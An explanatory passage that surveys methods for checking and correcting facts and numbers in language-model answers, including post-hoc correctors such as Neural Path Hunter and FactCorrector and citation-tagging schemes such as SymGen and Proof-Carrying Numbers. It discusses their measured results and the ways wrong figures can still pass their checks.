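OfficeQA Pro comes closest to isolating the steps, because its agents answered the same questions with and without help. A developer could do the same for population density by having the system answer a set of questions unaided, then with the right database rows, then with the rows and the formula, and finally with a calculator as well. The rise in accuracy at each stage would estimate how much the system loses at that step. The estimates would depend on the order in which help is added, since a calculator supplied first would help little while the rows were still wrong.

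## Checking and correcting an answer after it is written

After a model finishes an answer, software can either rewrite it or leave the text unchanged and mark the numbers that match a source. Rewriting is the older approach, and it is riskier because it can introduce errors into statements that were correct.

### Replacing a name in a finished reply

*Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) corrects replies from chatbots that receive facts from a knowledge graph but still stray from them. People checked 1,500 replies from a small GPT-2 model. Depending on how the model picked each token, between 21% and 40% of the replies contained something the graph did not support, usually a name. In a conversation about Roald Dahl, the chatbot wrote that he also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are by H. G. Wells. Neural Path Hunter changed the titles to *The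 BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

One method uses two networks to correct a chatbot's reply against a knowledge graph. The first, a critic, labels each word of the reply as supported or not. No labelled training examples existed, so the researchers made them by putting errors into correct replies. They either replaced a name with another of the same type or swapped the two names in a relation, for example by saying that a novel wrote its author. Software then blanks out the names the critic flags. The second network reads the words around each gap and produces a query, which software uses to score items in the part of the graph near the conversation's topic. It fills the gap with the best-scoring item. When the researchers blanked out names in reference replies, this step ranked the original name first 73% of the time.

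Human judges found unsupported content in 97.5% of 200 GPT-2 replies that the critic had flagged. After correction, they found it in 56.5%, and the share of replies they rated fluent fell from 92.5% to 88.5%. The sample left out every error the critic missed, and on a separate set of 500 replies the critic found only 61% of the unsupported wording.

The system still needed the critic. When the researchers removed it and replaced every name in the reply, an automatic faithfulness score fell from 26.5 to 18.2, whereas the full system raised it to 29.0. Replacing names that were already right did more harm than leaving the wrong ones in place. Unsupported statements can also be true. Of the dataset's own reference replies, 54.8% mention something that appears neither in the conversation nor in the nearby part of the graph, and much of that may be true.

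Saha (2025), in *Knowledge-Aware Self-Correction in Language Models via Structured Memory Graphs*, presents a simpler corrector that is only a demonstration. It uses fixed text patterns to extract a fact from a sentence, compares the fact with a hand-made graph, and substitutes the graph's value if they differ. The small model DistilGPT-2 made seven errors on 20 prompts, and the software corrected all of them. In those seven cases, the prompt already contained the false statement, such as the Eiffel Tower being in London, and the graph contained the correct answer. When Saha removed a quarter of the facts from the graph, the errors involving those facts went uncorrected. The software also flagged "NYC" as wrong because the graph listed "New York City".

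### Corrections that make an answer worse

The corrector in Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, from IBM Research, handles whole paragraphs and uses web search as its source. A language model splits the answer into short single statements, and software searches for pages about each one. A model then judges whether each page supports or contradicts each statement. From these judgements the system calculates the probability that each statement is true, treating anything above 50% as true, anything below as false and exactly 50% as unverified. Another model receives the false statements with the evidence against them, plus the unverified statements to remove, and rewrites the answer. The system scores the new version by its factual precision:

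precision = supported statements ÷ all statements

If precision has risen, the system keeps the rewrite and may go round again. Otherwise it keeps the earlier version.

The researchers tested this on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the answers contained errors that a language model had written on purpose. Precision, the share of statements that are supported, rose from 78% to 97% with Llama 3.3 70B and from 62% to 84% with gpt-oss-120b. These gains are less impressive than they look, because the program that scored the results also guides the corrections and runs on the same model. Deleting unsupported statements also raises precision, so an answer with seven supported statements out of ten reaches 100% if the other three are removed. Llama also reached 95% when it corrected the answers from memory alone. The researchers think the models may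 have seen similar Reddit posts in training.

A set of history questions gave a different picture. The original answers, which Llama 3.3 70B had written, were typically more than 89% precise already. The researchers compared FactCorrector with two published correctors and two simple prompts. CRITIC searches and revises repeatedly, and RAC checks and corrects each statement against its own documents. They reported a relative gain, 2 × (after − before) ÷ (after + before), where a negative number means the correction lowered precision:

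| Corrector | Mixtral 8x22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Granite 4.0 Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | +0.02 | +0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RAC | −0.01 | +0.03 | −0.06 | +0.12 |
| CRITIC | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Prompt, model's memory only | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.49 |
| Prompt, pages found for the question | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

For an answer that starts at 89%, a gain of −0.12 means a fall to about 79%, and −0.49 a fall to about 54%. The paper's table shows losses for the rivals in 12 of the 16 combinations and clear gains for RAC on two models, although according to the text all the rivals made the answers less factual. The general pattern still fits the override rule, which predicts losses here because a good answer has few errors to fix and many correct statements to spoil. FactCorrector had no losses largely because it discards any rewrite that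 scores lower, and the test used the same score.

Human raters give a better idea of the damage. They examined 30 of FactCorrector's corrections to the Reddit answers, which had on average 2.3 wrong statements and 4.4 correct ones. The rewrite fixed 67.4% of the wrong statements, but it failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. Suppose those rates held for any answer, and let w be the share of its statements that are wrong. The rewrite then fixes more than it loses only if

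0.674 × w > 0.277 × (1 − w)

which requires w to be above about 29%. An answer that is 89% right is far on the wrong side of that line. The real threshold is probably lower, since a better answer should trigger fewer edits, and a statement that has gone missing is less harmful than a false one. But in another test the researchers gave the correctors 100 true claims along with evidence both for and against them. A judge model found that FactCorrector kept the meaning of 87% with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama, so between 13 and 40 true claims in every hundred came out changed.

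Rewriting is also slow because the system compares every page with every statement. An answer with seven statements and three pages for each needs about 147 model judgements.

### Letting software fill in the value

If the model writes a reference instead of a figure, there is no figure to correct. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method in which the model receives a table of data and writes field names where the values belong. For the invented country, the model would write "The population is" followed by the name of the population field, and an ordinary program would insert 51,200,000. Readers can move the cursor over the number to see which field it came from. In RIG, the model writes its own value along with each reference.

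It is much easier to record where a number came from while the model is writing than to work it out later. The researchers behind SymGen judged its references in 20 basketball summaries and found 99.8% correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.5% for GPT-4. When they instead had software match numbers in the finished text to the table and guess which field each came from, it was right only 35% to 46% of the time. A table of basketball scores contains many equal numbers, so a 12 in the text could be one player's points or another's rebounds.

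With SymGen, the model could still cite the wrong variable without a human checker noticing, according to MIT News' *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (2024). The words around a cited number can also be false.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) extends this idea by having software that checks a number and then sets how it is displayed. Solatorio treats wrong figures as a problem of presentation, because a model that has been given the correct value can still show the user a different one, and most chat windows display both in the same way.

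The protocol starts from a claim, which is a database row with an identifier:

claim = (identifier, indicator, entity, time, value, unit, metadata)

In the paper's example, a user asks for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024:

1. The model sends a tool call to a data server, which returns the value 5.69201612823412 with the claim identifier 0328. The application stores its own copy of the claim.
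2. The model writes its answer. Its instructions require it to put every number from the data inside a tag that carries the claim's identifier.
3. Before the answer appears on screen, a program called the verifier finds each tag, looks up the claim and compares the two numbers under a stated policy.
4. The display shows a mark beside a number that passes and a warning beside one that fails. A number without a tag, which Solatorio calls bare, appears with no mark.

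The policy can allow one or more kinds of match:

| Match | A number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | it equals the stored value | 51,200,000 against 51,200,000 |
| Rounded | both numbers are equal after rounding to d decimal places | 5.7 against 5.692, with d = 1 |
| Alias | it equals the stored value after an approved change of scale | 51.2 million against 51,200,000 |
| Tolerance | it is close enough and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 51.5 million" against 51,200,000, with a 1% tolerance |

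The choice of matching policy matters even for correct answers. In the paper's example, the model correctly rounded a figure to 5.69%, but the policy required an exact match, so the display showed a warning. As Solatorio defines them, the kinds of match also don't combine. If the census had counted 51,203,417 people, "51.2 million" would fail the alias rule, because scaling it up gives 51,200,000. It would pass only with a tolerance and the word "about", which most people would leave out. The World Bank's *The problem PCN addresses* explains that developers declare a policy for each claim, so a drug dose can require an exact match while a growth rate allows rounding.

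### What the proof covers

Solatorio proves the main guarantee as a theorem, which states that any number the verifier marks as verified matches a claim under the policy. Only one branch of the verifier's code gives this mark, and the program reaches it only after finding the claim and a match that the policy allows. Every other case, including a missing tag, an identifier that doesn't exist and a failed comparison, ends in "unverified", which Solatorio calls fail-closed behaviour. Conversely, a number with a valid tag and an allowed match always gets the mark, because the verifier has no random element.

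Another result is that the model can't assign the mark itself, because the display calculates it from the comparison and ignores anything the model writes about verification. This is the main advance over the Michigan medical chatbot, where the model placed the asterisks that were meant to identify calculated numbers. However, the theorem covers only the verifier's internal label, not everything on the screen. The paper's sample code removes fake marks only inside the tags. If a model typed a check mark after an untagged number, it would still appear unless the developer filtered it out or gave the real mark a form that text can't imitate.

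Another result is that loosening a policy never removes the mark from a number that already had it. This is true if the looser policy accepts every match the stricter one does, but rounding to fewer decimals doesn't always meet that condition. For example, 5.46 and 5.54 match when rounded to one decimal, since both become 5.5, but not when rounded to whole numbers, since they become 5 and 6.

The check needs only one table lookup and one comparison per number. Solatorio acknowledges that the guarantee is very modest. It covers whether a number agrees with a chosen claim, but not whether the model's reasoning is sound or the data are true.

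### Wrong numbers that pass

The rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, which lets wrong figures pass. Suppose the true growth rate is 5.7%, the policy allows rounding to a whole number, and the model writes 6.4%. Both round to 6, so 6.4 gets the mark, as would any figure from 5.5 up to almost 6.5. But 6.4 is not a rounding of 5.7, and it is a larger error than the 6.0% that Solatorio uses to illustrate the problem. A developer could easily fix this by rounding only the stored value and requiring the displayed number to equal the result, so that 6 would pass and 6.4 would fail.

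A number tied to the wrong claim is harder to deal with. In the IMF's debt example, gross debt was 123.256 and net debt was 97.594. If the model writes "Gross debt was 97.594" and tags the number with the net debt claim, the number matches the claim exactly and the user sees it marked as verified. The verifier compares the number with the claim but does not check the sentence around it. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that a matching claim exists.

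A wrong unit can pass the check in the same way. The paper's sample instructions put the digits inside the tag and the currency outside it, so the sample code would accept 361,751,145,451.597 whether the next word was "dollars" or "pesos". *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), a system for checking claims in financial text, compares unit and scale as well as value, then marks each claim as supported, flags it for review or blocks it.

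Calculated figures have the opposite problem, because a correct one can appear without a mark. The invented country's density of 522.4 is in no database row, so it has no claim. A reader could reasonably trust the density less than the wrongly labelled debt figure. Solatorio leaves derived values such as ratios and totals to future work. The natural solution is for the calculator to issue its own claim, with the result, the unit, the name and version of the rule, and the identifiers of the population and area it used. The verifier could then repeat the division. The mark would show that the rule had returned 522.4, but the rule could still be wrong, like some of the calculators behind MedCalc-Bench.

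### Reading the words around the number

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared the numbers in research papers written by AI agents with the agents' own result files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in those files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only tested whether the value appeared somewhere accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. These papers are very different from answers about population, and an agent may have thousands of results to confuse, but giving net debt in place of gross debt is the same error.

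Their own checker compares words as well as digits. It measures how many words the text around a number, or its row and column headings in a table, shares with the label of each matching result. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the original number only if its word overlap is high enough and is higher than the overlap for all ten altered numbers. In one paper, 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that shared few words with the sentence, so the checker did not certify the number.

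The method certified only 23% of the claims. Human annotators traced 78 of the 85 certified claims (92%) to the right source. They could also trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another, so treating a missing mark as a sign of error would reject more good numbers than bad ones. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the good numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Either method may confuse gross debt with net debt, because their labels may differ by only one word.

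*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) studies the problem in a setting closer to a dialogue model. A program chooses the best credit cards for a household, and a language model explains the choice. Along with its text, the model lists the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim, and software drops any claim that fails one of four checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no number errors in 150 explanations, yet 47.9% of its claims failed, nearly always because they cited the wrong type of evidence. For example, a comparison between cards has to cite the record of which card won that category.

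Some of those claims failed only because the check is strict. GPT-4o-mini's 388 number errors include cases where it wrote 2400.0 and the program had stored 2400.00. One round of sending the failed claims back to Sonnet raised the share that passed from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the number of verified claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67, so the user got less information. The software also checks only the list, so it doesn't check any number that a model mentions in its prose but doesn't list.

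### Faithful and false

Suppose the real population in 2025 is 51.2 million, and that the model always tags its number with the claim for the 2025 population. The database may hold the right value, or it may still list 47 million from the old census as current. The table follows five answers through the check, and then shows what happens if software also replaces every number that fails:

| Database | Answer | Result of the check | True? | After replacement |
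|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2 million | 51.2 million | Verified | Yes | No change |
| 51.2 million | 49 million | Flagged | No | 51.2 million, now true |
| 47 million | 47 million | Verified | No | No change |
| 47 million | 51.2 million | Flagged | Yes | 47 million, now false |
| 47 million | 49 million | Flagged | No | 47 million, further off |

The check measures faithfulness, and it gives the right result in every row. It also agrees with the truth in the first two rows, where the database is correct, and in the last, where 49 million is wrong by either count. In the fourth row, the model has probably picked up the new count from recent text, and the correction replaces a true answer with a false one that cites an official source. Flagging the answer is safer than replacing it in this case, because the user still sees 51.2 million and has a reason to look further. RIG's side-by-side display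 has the same advantage.

The value of a mark therefore depends on two things outside the verifier, how often the model picks the right claim and how often the stored value is true. Leaving aside lucky matches,

P(true | verified) ≈ P(right claim) × P(stored value true)

With hypothetical rates of 95% and 98%, about 93% of the verified numbers would be true. Describing the data better and updating the database promptly would raise that figure, but making the comparison stricter would not. Showing the year beside the number would also help if the database records the year of the old count correctly.

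### Do the marks help anyone?

Solatorio's paper includes no accuracy test or user study of Proof-Carrying Numbers. It reports that models in early experiments tagged their numbers with "reasonable recall", but gives no figure, and it leaves users' reactions to the marks for future work. The World Bank has since released the software on a code page titled *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, but neither that page nor the documentation reports a test. The recall figure matters because an untagged number never gets a mark. If a model tagged only half of its numbers, half of the correct ones would look doubtful, and users might soon ignore the marks.

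The closest evidence on whether readers catch wrong claims is SymGen's study of 60 people. Each person checked four basketball summaries, two with labels on the numbers and two without, and decided whether each contained an error. The researchers had planted the errors by pointing a reference at a different field with a similar value, which is the wrong-claim error that Proof-Carrying Numbers can't detect. Readers could have seen the wrong field by moving the cursor over the labeled number. With labels, people were 20% faster and 5% more confident, but no better at finding the errors. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the hope that readers will catch wrong claims by themselves, and the added confidence is worrying.

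The wording of the marks may make this worse. The World Bank uses the protocol in Data360 Chat, a chatbot for its development statistics. Its *Data AI Chatbot* presents the marks as a way to "See which numbers you can trust" and explains that an unverified number means the model answered without data from a tool. By that definition, the model produced the flagged 5.69% for the Philippines without such data, although the number came from the database. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* more carefully describes the check as one of faithfulness to official data. A longer label than "verified", such as "matches World Bank, net debt, 2024", would put the name of the series next to the sentence about gross debt, where a reader might notice the difference.
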